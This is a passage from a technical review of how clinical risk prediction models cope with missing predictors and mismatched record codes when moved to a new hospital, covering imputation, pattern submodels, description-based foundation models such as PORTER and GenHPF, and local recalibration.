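The last answer, from the submodel that ignores lactate, is correct if the receiving hospital has the same kinds of patients as the development hospital. That submodel uses the outcomes of all 1,000 development patients, whether or not they were tested. The pattern submodel underestimates risk because it treats every patient at the receiving hospital as someone whose doctor saw no need for a test. Averaging overestimates risk because the patients with a result were sicker than the rest.

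Mercaldo and Blume criticise complete-case submodels because they are valid only if values are missing completely at random, which is a strong assumption. The criticism is fair when missing values depend on a doctor's judgement, but it applies much less when a hospital doesn't record a field at all, because the missingness then doesn't depend on the patient. Unlike pattern submodels, complete-case submodels can also be fitted for combinations of available fields that never occurred in the development data.

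The case for pattern submodels is strong when the same testing habits continue. Mercaldo and Blume prove that minimising the expected error within each pattern also minimises it overall:

overall error = Σ (share of patients with the pattern × error within the pattern)

The proof needs no assumption about why values are missing, but it does not cover the AUROC, which compares patients across missing-data patterns. In simulations and in data on 9,105 seriously ill patients, pattern submodels generally did better than the alternatives, including multiple imputation. Differences in how informative the missingness was in each test may explain much of the disagreement with Hoogland and colleagues.

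Refitting a submodel requires the development data, which the receiving hospital seldom has. The development hospital can solve this by publishing the main formula together with submodels that omit fields other hospitals are likely to lack. Fitting a version of the sepsis model without lactate, for example, would take little extra work.

### Missing indicators and trees

A missing indicator belongs in a model when values will be missing for the same reason in use as in the development data. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* proposes choosing a method for missing data separately for each predictor. A diagnosis with no entry counts as absent. Tests such as cholesterol get an indicator, because their absence may be informative. The researchers will use multiple imputation for predictors they expect to be always available in practice.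 This is sensible for gaps in individual patients' records, but the cholesterol indicator would mislead at a clinic that never releases cholesterol results.

Decision trees can handle missing values without imputation. At a branch such as "lactate above 3?", the training program tries sending patients with no lactate result down each side and keeps the choice that gives better predictions. Some programs instead substitute a question that splits patients in a similar way, such as "blood pressure below 90?".

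If every development patient had a lactate result, the program cannot learn which branch to use when lactate is missing, so it uses a default. At a hospital without lactate, it sends every patient down that branch. If the tree ends at this question, it predicts the same risk for everyone, either about 3% or about 27%, when the correct estimate is 7.7%. Following both branches and weighting them 80 to 20 would give the correct estimate, but this is averaging again and needs the same information about likely lactate values.

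### Matching development, testing and use

Developers, testers and hospitals often handle missing data differently. In *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of cardiovascular risk models for people with type 2 diabetes, only seven of the 13 studies that both developed and externally validated a model used the same strategy for both steps. Tsvetanova and colleagues examined which combinations of methods are compatible. They required a development method that reduces the model's performance in use as little as possible, and a testing method that gives an unbiased estimate of that performance.

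Their simulation had two predictors, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. They created 600 scenarios by varying settings such as why values were missing and how strongly the predictors were correlated. They ran each scenario 100 times, with 100,000 patients for model development and 100,000 for testing.

| Planned handling of gaps in use | Method for development and testing | Other methods that came close |
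|---|---|---|
| No prediction until every value is known | Complete data, or multiple imputation that includes the outcome | Developing on complete cases, unless the gaps depended on the outcome |
| Mean imputation | Mean imputation | None |
| Regression imputation | Regression imputation | Multiple imputation that includes the outcome |
| Multiple imputation without the outcome | The same | None |
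| Pattern submodels | Pattern submodels | None |

During development, multiple imputation should include the outcome. Otherwise, septic patients without a lactate result receive the same mix of lactates as other patients with the same blood pressure, and the fitted weight for lactate is too small. Regression imputation should never include the outcome, because the filled-in lactate would then be partly derived from what the model is meant to predict. No method can use the outcome at the bedside, because it isn't known yet.

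When a value itself affected whether it was recorded, no method of filling in missing test data correctly estimated how the model would perform with complete data.

Tsvetanova and colleagues then used records of 6,600 lung operations in Manchester and Liverpool. Of these patients, 204 died within 90 days of surgery, and 1,208 had no recorded measure of how well their lungs absorb gas. The team developed models on 100 resampled versions of the data and tested them on the original data. Regression imputation and multiple imputation gave similar estimates of performance. Testing with mean imputation, complete cases or pattern submodels gave quite different results from those a hospital would see in practice if it used regression imputation or multiple imputation.

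Part of the conclusion is true by definition. The team measured each testing method's bias against performance under the planned method, so the planned method always had zero bias. The useful findings are how often the other methods failed and that the error depended mainly on the testing method, not on how the developers had filled gaps in their own data. A hospital testing somebody else's model should therefore handle gaps as it will in daily use, even if the developers handled them differently.

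QRISK, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, handles missing data differently in development and in use. Its developers filled in missing values with multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model that will be used on patients with complete data. But doctors can also use QRISK when values are missing, and the calculator then replaces them with means. Tsvetanova and colleagues would ideally have two models, one for patients with complete data and one for patients with missing values.

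Some researchers disagree about whether to refit the imputation equations to local data. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) advises against refitting during testing because it biases the performance estimate. Nijman and colleagues recommend updating the equations in new settings. Both can be right if a hospital tests the same equations it will use at the bedside. If the hospital doesn't record a field, it can't update the equation for that field unless it collects some local values.

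Martin and colleagues also found that developing a model on incomplete data requires more patients. In some simulated scenarios, matching a model built on complete data took up to twice the usual minimum. A small hospital training its own model on incomplete records may therefore have too few patients even if it meets that minimum.

### Intensive care records

Real hospital records have many more predictors than these simulations, and they contain repeated measurements. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, used records of 886 children on breathing tubes in a Californian intensive care unit. They divided each stay into four-hour windows with 99 variables, and 18.2% of the values were missing. They filled these gaps to complete the data set, then deleted values in various ways to create 300 incomplete versions for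 each of two outcomes: whether doctors could successfully remove the tube, and the child's next blood pressure.

Carrying a patient's last recorded value forward, the simplest method that uses the patient's history, had the lowest imputation error and generally gave the best predictions, ahead of random forests and other methods that need far more computing. The advantage averaged only 1.28%, ranging from slightly worse to 7.2% better. Tree models that accept missing values also performed reasonably well. The amount of missing data mattered more than the reason it was missing.

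The complete data set may have favoured the best-performing method, because Digitale and colleagues had filled many of the original gaps by linear interpolation between the previous and next values or by copying the nearest one. This makes a filled value resemble the last one recorded. But over 80% of the values were recorded, not filled, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Carrying the last value forward doesn't work for a field the hospital doesn't record, or for a patient who has just arrived, because there is no earlier value to use. For the sepsis model, carrying lactate forward could help on the second day of a stay at a hospital that measures it, but not in the first hour in the emergency department.

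### Training on hospitals with different fields

In the cases discussed so far, the development data included every predictor. When several hospitals train a model together, each may lack a different group of fields. Statisticians call this blockwise-missing data.

| Hospital | Blood pressure | Albumin | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |

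A researcher can estimate lactate at hospital B from blood pressure and albumin, using patients from hospital A, or from blood pressure alone, using patients from hospitals A and C. The second estimate uses more patients but fewer fields. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines several such estimates instead of choosing one.

Hospital A is essential here because it is the only one that records both albumin and lactate. Without it, the researcher could not learn how the two are related among patients with the same blood pressure, however much data B and C had. The researcher would have to assume an answer, usually that the two are unrelated among those patients.

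Li and colleagues found that imputing whole blocks can also distort estimates of how much each predictor contributes to a model's performance. The squared error of these estimates was up to 3.1 times as large with imputation as with methods that don't impute. On data from several clinical centres, imputation was sometimes worse than discarding all the incomplete sites. Li and colleagues' own method screens out sites whose data don't fit, then starts from the complete site and uses the remaining ones only to reduce random error. In simulations, the screening test caught 82% of moderately different sites and all of the very different ones. These results are a reason for caution, but they concern the importance of predictors and don't measure how much imputation harms predictions of risk.

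### Deleting fields at random during training

A developer can also train one model to work with many sets of fields by hiding fields at random during training. When lactate is hidden, the model's best prediction is the average outcome of patients with the same remaining values. With enough data, the model learns this averaged risk for each set of fields, so the developer doesn't have to write down an integral or fit 2^P submodels.

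*SHIFT* applies this idea to predicting survival after a cancer diagnosis. It uses a transformer, a type of neural network that can process a varying number of inputs. For each patient in each round of training, it hides a random number of genomic features, up to half of them. A mask stops the network from using the hidden features, and does the same for features that are absent at a new hospital.

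The hardest test was on the group of 102 American lung cancer patients, who had only 22 of the 197 features. The C-index in this table is similar to the AUROC, but it measures how well a model ranks patients by survival time. A score of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

| Model | Handling of the 175 absent features | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Masked | 0.570 |
| Cox regression | Training means inserted | 0.570 |
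| SHIFT without random hiding | Masked | 0.555 |
| Best other model trained on the 22 shared features | None needed | 0.528 |
| XGBoost, a tree method | Accepted as gaps | 0.520 |
| Cox regression | Values copied from similar patients | 0.496 |

SHIFT only matched Cox regression, a standard survival method from 1972, with missing values replaced by means. All the results are close to chance, and with 102 patients, most of the differences could be due to luck. Raising the limit on the share of features to hide from half to three quarters lowered SHIFT's C-index from 0.570 to 0.542. Half was chosen because it worked most consistently, but this was judged partly on these same external patients, so 0.570 may be slightly too high.

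Random hiding raised the C-index from 0.501 to 0.567 in a group of German brain tumour patients who had every feature, perhaps because it stops a model from depending too heavily on a few inputs. Adding the incomplete American patients to the training data raised performance on a different group of lung cancer patients from 0.602 to 0.629, so a hospital that lacks most of the fields may still be worth including in training.

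Genomic data differ from the data in a sepsis model. Most of the lung cancer features record whether a gene is mutated, and if most mutations are rare, the mean is close to the true value for most patients. Lactate varies much more between patients, and doctors order the test when they have a clinical reason to. SHIFT also hides features independently, while a real hospital tends to lack related fields together, such as everything from one analyser. The paper reports only how well the predictions rank patients, so it is unknown whether the predicted risks were well calibrated.

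### Testing where nobody collected a predictor

Held, Kessels and colleagues (2016) write in *Methods for Handling Missing Variables in Risk Prediction Models* that uncollected predictors are the main obstacle to external validation. Researchers often exclude any data set that lacks even one of a model's predictors. For *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, researchers planned to test each model only in studies that had recorded all its predictors. They knew they could impute the missing ones from other studies but decided against it for practical reasons.

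Held and colleagues tested the alternative on 7,892 patients with the lung disease chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in nine groups. The model predicted death within three years from age, breathlessness and airflow obstruction. They deleted the breathlessness scores of a whole group, filled them in by six methods and compared the results with those from the full data. Every method was better than leaving the group out. The best was multiple imputation with a separate intercept for each group, which allows patients in one group to be more breathless on average than patients in another with the same age and airflow.

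This validation shows how the model would perform if the hospital recorded breathlessness. Martin and colleagues distinguish this ideal performance from pragmatic performance, which is how well the model does with the data gaps that occur in use. A hospital deciding whether to buy a lactate analyser needs the ideal figure, but that figure would be too optimistic for a hospital that will run the model without lactate, which needs the pragmatic one.

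The ideal figure is also partly circular. To fill in the missing breathlessness values, the researcher assumes that breathlessness is related to age, airflow and death as it is in the other groups. If breathlessness predicts death less well at this hospital, the imputed values will hide the problem that the validation should reveal.

Pragmatic performance is easier to measure. The hospital takes past patients whose outcomes it knows, applies the submodel or imputation it plans to use, and calculates discrimination and calibration. It needs no lactate values, and it can use the same outcomes later to refit the model. If the developers recommend a way to handle missing data, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises testing that method first. Otherwise, it suggests testing several plausible methods.

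## Models that read what a record means instead of its code

A prediction model that accepts only a fixed list of codes can't use results sent under any other code. Even if a hospital measures lactate in every patient with suspected sepsis, the results won't affect the model's risk estimates if the hospital's lactate code isn't on the list. Researchers have tried to remove this limit by giving the model a description of each event, such as "lactate in arterial blood", instead of its code.

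### Events with unknown codes

Many newer prediction models build on a foundation model for health records, a large model trained on many patients' event histories without a specific task and then reused for many predictions. Before training, a program turns each event into a token from a fixed vocabulary. A token can stand for a code alone, such as a diagnosis, or for a code plus a range of values, such as "lactate, highest tenth of results". The model stores a row of numbers for each token and adjusts it during training.

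If the next hospital uses a different code for the same blood test, the model has no entry for that code. The program then drops the event, and nothing in the model's input shows that a result is missing.

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such unknown tokens are. The researchers trained models on the records of about 2 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and applied them to MIMIC, a dataset of adult patients at a Boston hospital. The Toronto vocabulary had no token for 69.8% of the Boston events. The share was above 85% among events without a numeric value, such as diagnoses.

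The team kept the Toronto model unchanged and used Boston data only to train a simple classifier for each of 13 outcomes. The best version reached a mean AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained from scratch in Boston. This gap of 0.027 seems small for a model that could not recognise most events. One likely reason is that ten of the 13 outcomes were abnormal laboratory results, and the Toronto vocabulary covered numeric results better than other events.

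Unknown codes may also explain only part of the loss. The median age at admission was 7 in Toronto and 54 in Boston, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from differences in patients and hospitals.

One possible remedy is to split the tokens, so that "highest tenth" is a token of its own and the model can combine it with any test. This shrinks the vocabulary from 25,263 tokens to 10,889, but models with split tokens did worse on 73 of 74 prediction tasks in Toronto, and in Boston they were again behind by about 0.008. "Highest tenth" suggests diabetes after a glucose code and kidney trouble after a creatinine code, and the model had to learn each such pairing from limited data. Splitting also doesn't help if the test's code is unknown.

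Both hospitals had already mapped their data to OMOP, so the 69.8% is what remained after mapping. Models with fixed vocabularies still depend on this mapping. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (Nicora, Negri and colleagues, 2026) converted an Italian hospital's data to OMOP before applying an American model to 99,884 admissions there.

### From codes to descriptions

An early attempt to avoid manual mapping used FHIR. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) converted the records of 216,221 stays at two American hospital systems to FHIR resources but left each system's own codes in place. Its neural networks used the whole record in chronological order. One day after admission, they predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 at the two systems, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a logistic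 regression with 28 predictors.

However, the team trained a separate model for each hospital system. The same program could run at both, but neither trained model could move to the other. Rajkomar and colleagues said the unharmonised codes limited transfer. Their approach suits a large hospital with its own training data, but a small hospital would still need a model trained elsewhere.

A group at the Korean university KAIST took the next step with a method called DescEmb. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding*, give the example of an infusion of nitroglycerin, a heart drug. The eICU database records it as "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)". MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC, has three different item numbers for it. A model with a fixed vocabulary treats these as four unrelated events. DescEmb replaces the lookup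 with a text encoder, a small language model that turns words into a row of numbers:

code-based: row of numbers = table[30049]

description-based: row of numbers = encoder("Nitroglycerin")

Two hospitals may share no codes, but their descriptions use many of the same words if the staff write in the same language.

A standard text encoder may split 1351 into "13" and "51", which obscures the number's size. DescEmb instead splits every number into digits and marks each digit's place, so that the 1 in the thousands place differs from the 1 in the ones place.

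Hur and colleagues trained models on one database and then continued training them on the other. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model finds most of the patients with the outcome and raises few false alarms. Random ranking gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients with the outcome. For predicting death in eICU, earlier training on MIMIC-III raised the AUPRC of one DescEmb model from 0.224 to 0.246, while the code-based model's fell from 0.240 to 0.233. For readmission, the same DescEmb model's AUPRC fell from 0.289 to 0.274.

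DescEmb still required someone to choose matching columns in each database. The column for a laboratory value, for example, is "labResult" in eICU and "VALUENUM" in MIMIC-III. DescEmb's successors also turn the column names into text. *GenHPF* (Hur, Oh and colleagues, 2022) feeds the encoder the event type and nearly every column name and value, so nobody has to match the columns.

They also tested the models with no training on the receiving database. The table shows AUROCs averaged over 12 tasks, such as predicting death, a long stay or an abnormal platelet count.

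| Move | Code-based model, no local training | GenHPF, no local training | GenHPF trained only on the receiving database |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to eICU | 0.505 | 0.610 | 0.817 |
| eICU to MIMIC-IV | 0.535 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III | 0.525 | 0.729 | 0.831 |

The code-based model did little better than chance. Using descriptions instead of codes helped, but an AUROC of 0.61 is far too low for hospital use. The third move worked much better, perhaps because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so the wording, the tests and some of the patients are the same.

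Part of the shortfall in the first two moves may come from how the outcome classes were numbered. One task sorts white blood cell counts into three classes. The smallest is class 0 in both versions of MIMIC (about 4% of patients) but class 2 in eICU (2.6%). The difference may be a misprint in the table. If the classes really were numbered differently, no model could have transferred on that task, however well it handled descriptions.

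After further training on all of the receiving database's data, GenHPF outperformed the code-based model by only 0.003 to 0.006. Descriptions are therefore most useful to a hospital with little data of its own.

Hur, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *UniHPF*, report similar results for a closely related model. When they moved models from MIMIC-III to eICU without further training, the AUPRC for predicting death was 0.135 with descriptions and 0.035 with codes. A description-based model trained on eICU reached 0.169. When they moved models from eICU to MIMIC-III to predict readmission, codes did slightly better than descriptions (0.068 compared with 0.055), but neither model was very useful.

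### How PORTER works

The Toronto group went on to build a foundation model with descriptions as its input. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, trained it on 2.1 million patients of the same children's hospital. It handles a patient's record in five steps:

1. A program writes a short description of each event from a template, such as "Measurement: Lactate".
2. A text encoder called BioLORD, which other researchers had trained on biomedical terms, turns the description into 768 numbers. The encoder is frozen, meaning that PORTER's training does not change it. It processes each distinct description once, and the program stores the result.
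3. If the event has a numeric value, a separate small network adjusts those numbers according to the value.
4. A transformer with 116 million parameters processes the patient's events in order of time. It learned to do this by predicting the next event in each history. After training it is frozen too, and it summarises a patient's history as a row of numbers.
5. For each outcome, a logistic regression computes the risk from that summary.

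In the fourth step, the transformer still predicted tokens from a fixed list. After training, the team discarded the part that made these predictions, so the list doesn't restrict which events the model can accept as input at another hospital.

The third step starts with the laboratory's normal range:

scaled value = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

A result at the lower limit becomes 0 and one at the upper limit becomes 1. The program cuts off anything below −2 or above 3. If it has no normal range, it uses ln(1 + |value|) / 7 instead, with a maximum of 1.5. Extra inputs tell the network which formula applied. The network then produces two rows of numbers, γ and β, and combines them with the numbers for the description:

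event = (1 + γ) × description + β

For an event without a value, γ and β are zero, and the description passes through unchanged.

Suppose a laboratory's normal range for lactate is 0.5 to 2.0 millimoles per litre, or 4.5 to 18 milligrams per decilitre.

| Lactate | Scaled value with the normal range | Scaled value without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 mmol/L | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 36 mg/dL (the same level) | 2.33 | 0.52 |
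| 5.0 mmol/L | 3 | 0.26 |
| 12.0 mmol/L | 3 (cut off from 7.67) | 0.37 |

Expressing a lab value relative to its normal range cancels out the unit. This prevents one of the most dangerous errors in moving a model, in which the same blood level gives two different inputs because the units differ. The cut-off affects no more than 1% of the Toronto training data, but it hides differences between extreme values. In this example, lactates of 12 and 5 give the model the same input, although the patient with 12 is in far greater danger.

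Scaling by the normal range also makes the same result scale differently when laboratories use different ranges. The glucose result of 105 in the earlier mapping example becomes 1.21 at hospital A, where the range is 70 to 99, and 0.88 at hospital B, where it is 70 to 110.

### Three tests in Toronto and Boston

Guo and colleagues compared PORTER with a fixed-vocabulary model that had the same transformer and training. Both had a mean AUROC of 0.884 on 74 tasks at the Toronto hospital where they were trained, so using descriptions instead of codes did not lower average performance there.

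The second test kept the same Toronto patients, outcomes and dates but changed the event descriptions, using only the hospital's own terms instead of the OMOP terms used in training. The two sets of descriptions, one with about 20,000 entries and the other with more than 500,000, had only two in common. The fixed-vocabulary model could not run on the renamed data. PORTER reached 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a fixed-vocabulary model trained on the hospital's own terms.

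The paper describes this as recovering 97.1% of the performance, which is 0.848 divided by 0.873. Random ranking already gives 0.5, so comparing only the parts above 0.5 is fairer and gives 93%.

The third test applied the Toronto models to Boston data. PORTER had a mean AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the fixed-vocabulary model, and did better on 31 of 36 tasks. A model trained in Boston reached 0.848, so PORTER closed about a third of the gap between the fixed-vocabulary model and the local one. These figures aren't comparable with those of the earlier tokenization study, which used 13 tasks. The fixed-vocabulary model dropped 69% of the Boston events, while PORTER used all of them. Yet the fixed-vocabulary model was clearly better at predicting abnormally large or small red blood cells, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.856 compared with PORTER's 0.793 and 0.806.

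The team also trained altered versions of PORTER that help explain these results. One assigns each distinct description a random vector, so two names for the same test get unrelated vectors.

| Model | Toronto | Toronto, renamed events | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random numbers for descriptions | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| No numeric values | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.804 |
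| Numeric values written into the description | 0.880 | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.884 | Cannot run | 0.810 |

With random numbers, the AUROC on the renamed data was still 0.780, although almost none of the descriptions matched those from training. This version had the numeric values and the timing of events, and its logistic regressions were trained on the renamed data. The meaning of the descriptions therefore raised the AUROC by 0.068, from 0.780 to 0.848.

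The claim that PORTER transfers without retraining also needs qualifying, because it is true of the transformer but not of the last step. In all three tests, the team trained a logistic regression for each outcome on patients from the receiving data whose outcomes they knew. A hospital using PORTER would have to do the same. The GenHPF test without local training was much harder, which probably explains some of the difference in how well the two models seem to transfer.

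In Boston, representing the descriptions by their meaning rather than by random numbers raised PORTER's score by only 0.011. Numeric values mattered more, because without them PORTER's score fell to 0.804, below that of the fixed-vocabulary model. PORTER's lead in Boston therefore depends on its separate path for numbers as well as on the descriptions.

The choice of text encoder also affected performance on the renamed data, where the smallest of the three scored highest. BioLORD, with about 0.1 billion parameters, reached 0.848, compared with 0.840 for a general-purpose encoder with 8 billion and 0.818 for one with 0.6 billion. BioLORD's developers had trained it to assign similar numbers to different names for the same medical concept, which this test requires. In Boston, the three encoders scored within 0.004 of each other.

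All these results are AUROCs, which do not measure whether the predicted risks are well calibrated. None of the tasks was to predict sepsis, and 33 of the 36 Boston tasks were to predict abnormal laboratory results.

### Writing out the whole record

PORTER encodes one event at a time. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) instead writes out a patient's entire history as a document and gives it to a large language model. The language model turns the document into a row of numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to predict the outcome. No event needs a token in a special vocabulary, and a hospital doesn't have to train a foundation model first.

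Guo and colleagues built a version of this method to compare with PORTER. Each document began with an instruction such as "will the patient need surgery", followed by the patient's age and sex, recent measurements and past visits. An 8-billion-parameter model encoded up to 8,192 tokens of each document. On the 74 Toronto tasks, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.884 for PORTER, which did better on 69 of the tasks. PORTER's lead was largest when each task had 32 to 512 training examples.

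PORTER had one advantage in the comparison because it had trained on millions of patient histories from that hospital and the language model had not. It would not have this advantage at a receiving hospital, where neither model would have trained on the local records. The team did not run the language model on the renamed data or in Boston, so the results do not show which method transfers better.

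The difference in computation between the language model and PORTER depends on the number of tasks. Over all 74 tasks, the language model needed 329 times as much computation as PORTER, including PORTER's training. Most of this difference arises because the instruction at the top of the document changes with the task, so the language model has to process every patient's history 74 times. With one general instruction for all tasks, the factor would be roughly four. For fewer than about 256 admissions per task, the language model needed less computation than PORTER because it required no training on patient histories.

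Text encoders are known to handle numbers poorly. When the Toronto team wrote values, units and normal ranges into PORTER's descriptions, the model did slightly worse in Boston than with no values (0.801 compared with 0.804). The team also checked whether encoded events moved steadily further from those with the lowest values as a test result rose. The median rank correlation between the result and this distance was 1.00 when numbers had a separate path and 0.67 when they were written as text. However, this experiment used the small BioLORD encoder, and a large language model may handle text such as "lactate 4.0 (high)" better.

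Writing records out as text doesn't remove all the mapping either. The program used lists of codes that people had drawn up to select measurements for the vital signs and laboratory results sections. If a hospital's lactate code isn't on the list, the document won't include lactate among the recent results.

Newer methods may improve the document. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a language model uses data from patients with known outcomes to select which facts to extract for the task. The study reports better accuracy with this method than with writing out the record.

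Some evidence suggests that language models trained at one hospital work at another. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested its own model, Lang1, on predicting readmission in Boston.

The version trained on Boston examples beat the one trained on New York examples by only 1.2% in AUROC. A general-purpose model of the same size did 2.5% better when trained on the New York examples, probably because there were more of them.

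### Renamed, unfamiliar and absent events

Descriptions clearly help when two hospitals have different names for the same event. Most of the experiments mix this case with the one where a hospital never recorded the event, so it is hard to tell from them whether descriptions help there too.

| Experiment | Names of events | Events recorded | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER on renamed Toronto data | Different | Same | Same |
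| GenHPF from MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III | Different | Probably similar | Same hospital, overlapping years |
| DescEmb, UniHPF and GenHPF between MIMIC and eICU | Different | Different | Different |
| Both Toronto models in Boston | Partly aligned by OMOP | Different | Different |

Only the first experiment isolates the effect of names. It is good evidence for using descriptions, but it doesn't test what happens when fields are absent, because every event in the original data was also in the renamed data, with the same value and normal range.

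The Boston tests are harder to interpret. Both hospitals' records already used OMOP's shared terms, but only 1,153 of the 36,524 Boston descriptions also occurred in Toronto. Some of the others must be facts that Toronto records under a different OMOP term, which better mapping could fix. Others are probably events that a children's hospital seldom or never records, such as diseases of old age. Nobody has counted how many descriptions fall into each group.

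Descriptions have an advantage over mapping when the receiving hospital records events that the development hospital did not. If Boston gives a drug that Toronto never used, Toronto has no code to map it to. A text encoder can still represent the drug with numbers similar to those of related drugs, so the model can make some use of it.

This approach does not help when the receiving hospital records less. If nobody there measures lactate, there is no lactate event for the encoder to process. PORTER would still produce a risk, and its last step would adapt to some extent, because it is a logistic regression trained on local outcomes and can use only what the local records contain. In this respect it resembles a submodel fitted without lactate. But the frozen transformer was trained on Toronto histories, in which a missing lactate test may mean that the doctor wasn't worried. Its summary of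 a patient at the new hospital could still reflect that association.

None of these papers tests the effect of removing a single field from the receiving hospital's data, but two results come close. PORTER lost 0.011 in Toronto and 0.019 in Boston without numeric values, even though it still had a description of every test. GenHPF's average AUROC on MIMIC-III was 0.784 with laboratory tests alone and 0.831 with prescriptions and infusions added. On eICU the figures were 0.790 and 0.817. Both models were trained without the missing data, so the losses reflect missing information rather than a mismatch between training and test data. If the averages cover the same tasks, GenHPF lost more from missing whole types of record than PORTER gained in Boston from using descriptions.

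Descriptions can also fail for events that a hospital did record. The label "51237" gives a text encoder no information about which laboratory test was done, and "PH" is ambiguous. GenHPF works only between hospitals that use the same language, though Guo and colleagues cite later work that extends the approach to several languages. Similar names can also mislead. Lactate and lactate dehydrogenase are different blood tests, and an encoder that represented them similarly would make a sign of sepsis harder to distinguish from a general sign of tissue damage.

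The Toronto team did check that different names for the same concept had more similar numbers than names for different concepts. But they compared each name with 32 others from the same broad category, such as all measurements. Few of those would be easily confused with it, as lactate dehydrogenase is with lactate, so the check was fairly easy to pass.

Such mistakes are harder to notice than dropped events. With a fixed vocabulary, a hospital can count the events that the model discards, and a figure of 69% is an obvious warning. PORTER discards nothing, so this count would be zero even if the encoder had misinterpreted half the laboratory's test names. A hospital could instead list the most similar description from the development hospital for each of its own common events and ask a laboratory specialist to check the matches. The reverse search would show which of the development hospital's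 common events have no close match in the local data.

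## Adapting and checking a model at the receiving hospital

A receiving hospital's options for adapting a prediction model range from changing a single number to training a new model on its own patients. Larger changes need more local data.

| Adaptation | Local data needed | Effect when a field is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the intercept | The rate of the outcome, and predictions for a sample of patients | Corrects the average risk |
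| Recalibrate | Predictions and outcomes for the same patients | Corrects the average and the spread of risks |
| Refit on the available fields | Fields and outcomes for enough patients to estimate every weight | Also corrects the other predictors' weights |
| Continue training a shared model | Event histories of perhaps 100,000 patients, plus outcomes | Probably similar to refitting, but untested for a single field |
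| Train a new model | Usually the most | The model never depends on the field |

None of these methods recovers the information from a test that the hospital never did. They differ in how well the model uses the remaining fields.

### Resetting the intercept and recalibrating

A hospital resets the intercept by changing b₀ until the average predicted risk equals the local outcome rate. Recalibration also rescales the risks. The hospital takes the original log-odds z, fits a + b × z to local outcomes as in the calibration check, and uses the result as the new log-odds. As long as b is positive, neither method changes how patients rank by predicted risk, so the AUROC stays the same.

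The invented model from earlier, log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 0.5 × lactate, is now used at a hospital that records blood pressure but not lactate. Of 1,000 patients, 700 have normal blood pressure and 300 have low blood pressure. In truth, 20% of those with normal pressure and 50% of those with low pressure have a lactate of 6, and everyone else has a lactate of 1. The program fills in 1 for all 1,000 patients.

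| Adaptation | Risk with normal blood pressure | Risk with low blood pressure | O/E ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.4 | 0.50 |
| Intercept reset | 9.9% | 9.9% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Refitted on blood pressure | 7.7% | 14.9% | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Lactate field restored | 2.9% or 26.9% | 2.9% or 26.9% | 1.0 | 0.78 |

Resetting the intercept corrects the predicted number of cases, but the model still sends no alerts at a 10% threshold. Full recalibration can't do better, because the hospital can't estimate b when z is the same for every patient. The refitted model sends alerts for the 300 patients with low blood pressure, who include 45 of the 99 cases. Most of the lost ability to rank patients by risk returns only with the lactate results.

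Recalibration is worthwhile even when a model ranks patients well. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained a logistic regression on about half of 46 eICU hospitals and used it to predict deaths at the others. Across these test hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and its ratio of observed to expected deaths from 0.56 to 1.43. At the largest test hospital, they added local patients 200 at a time, using them both to recalibrate the shared model and to train a new one. The shared model's AUROC stayed at 0.849, while the local model's started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after 2,400 patients.

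### Weighting models from other hospitals

A hospital with outcomes for only a few dozen patients can use them to choose among existing models. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, published in November, combine models from several sites with models trained on all the sites' data together:

prediction = w₁ × model 1 + w₂ × model 2 + …

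The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The program picks the weights that minimize squared error on the local patients, so models from similar sites tend to get more weight.

In simulations with moderate differences between sites, the method had an error of 0.016 with 25 local patients, compared with 0.028 for a model trained on those 25 alone. With 150 local patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. With no local patients, the method had no advantage, and when the sites differed most, it did worse than pooling all the data (0.103 compared with 0.080).

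The gains on real data were smaller. Bayly and colleagues predicted progression to dementia in 1,850 people with mild cognitive impairment at ten American centres. Compared with pooling, the method had a lower error at six centres, about the same error at three and a higher error at one. One of the clearest gains, a fall in error from 0.141 to 0.124, was at a centre with 124 people, where each test used only about 37 of them. Bayly and colleagues think the method works best when another site is similar, but their results only partly support this. Centre G gained little despite having a close match, and centre B gained without one.

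The method assumes that every site measures every predictor. A hospital that doesn't measure lactate would need candidate models that don't use it. Data from local patients also help only once the patients' outcomes are known, which takes days for sepsis but years for dementia.

### Refitting with shared and local fields

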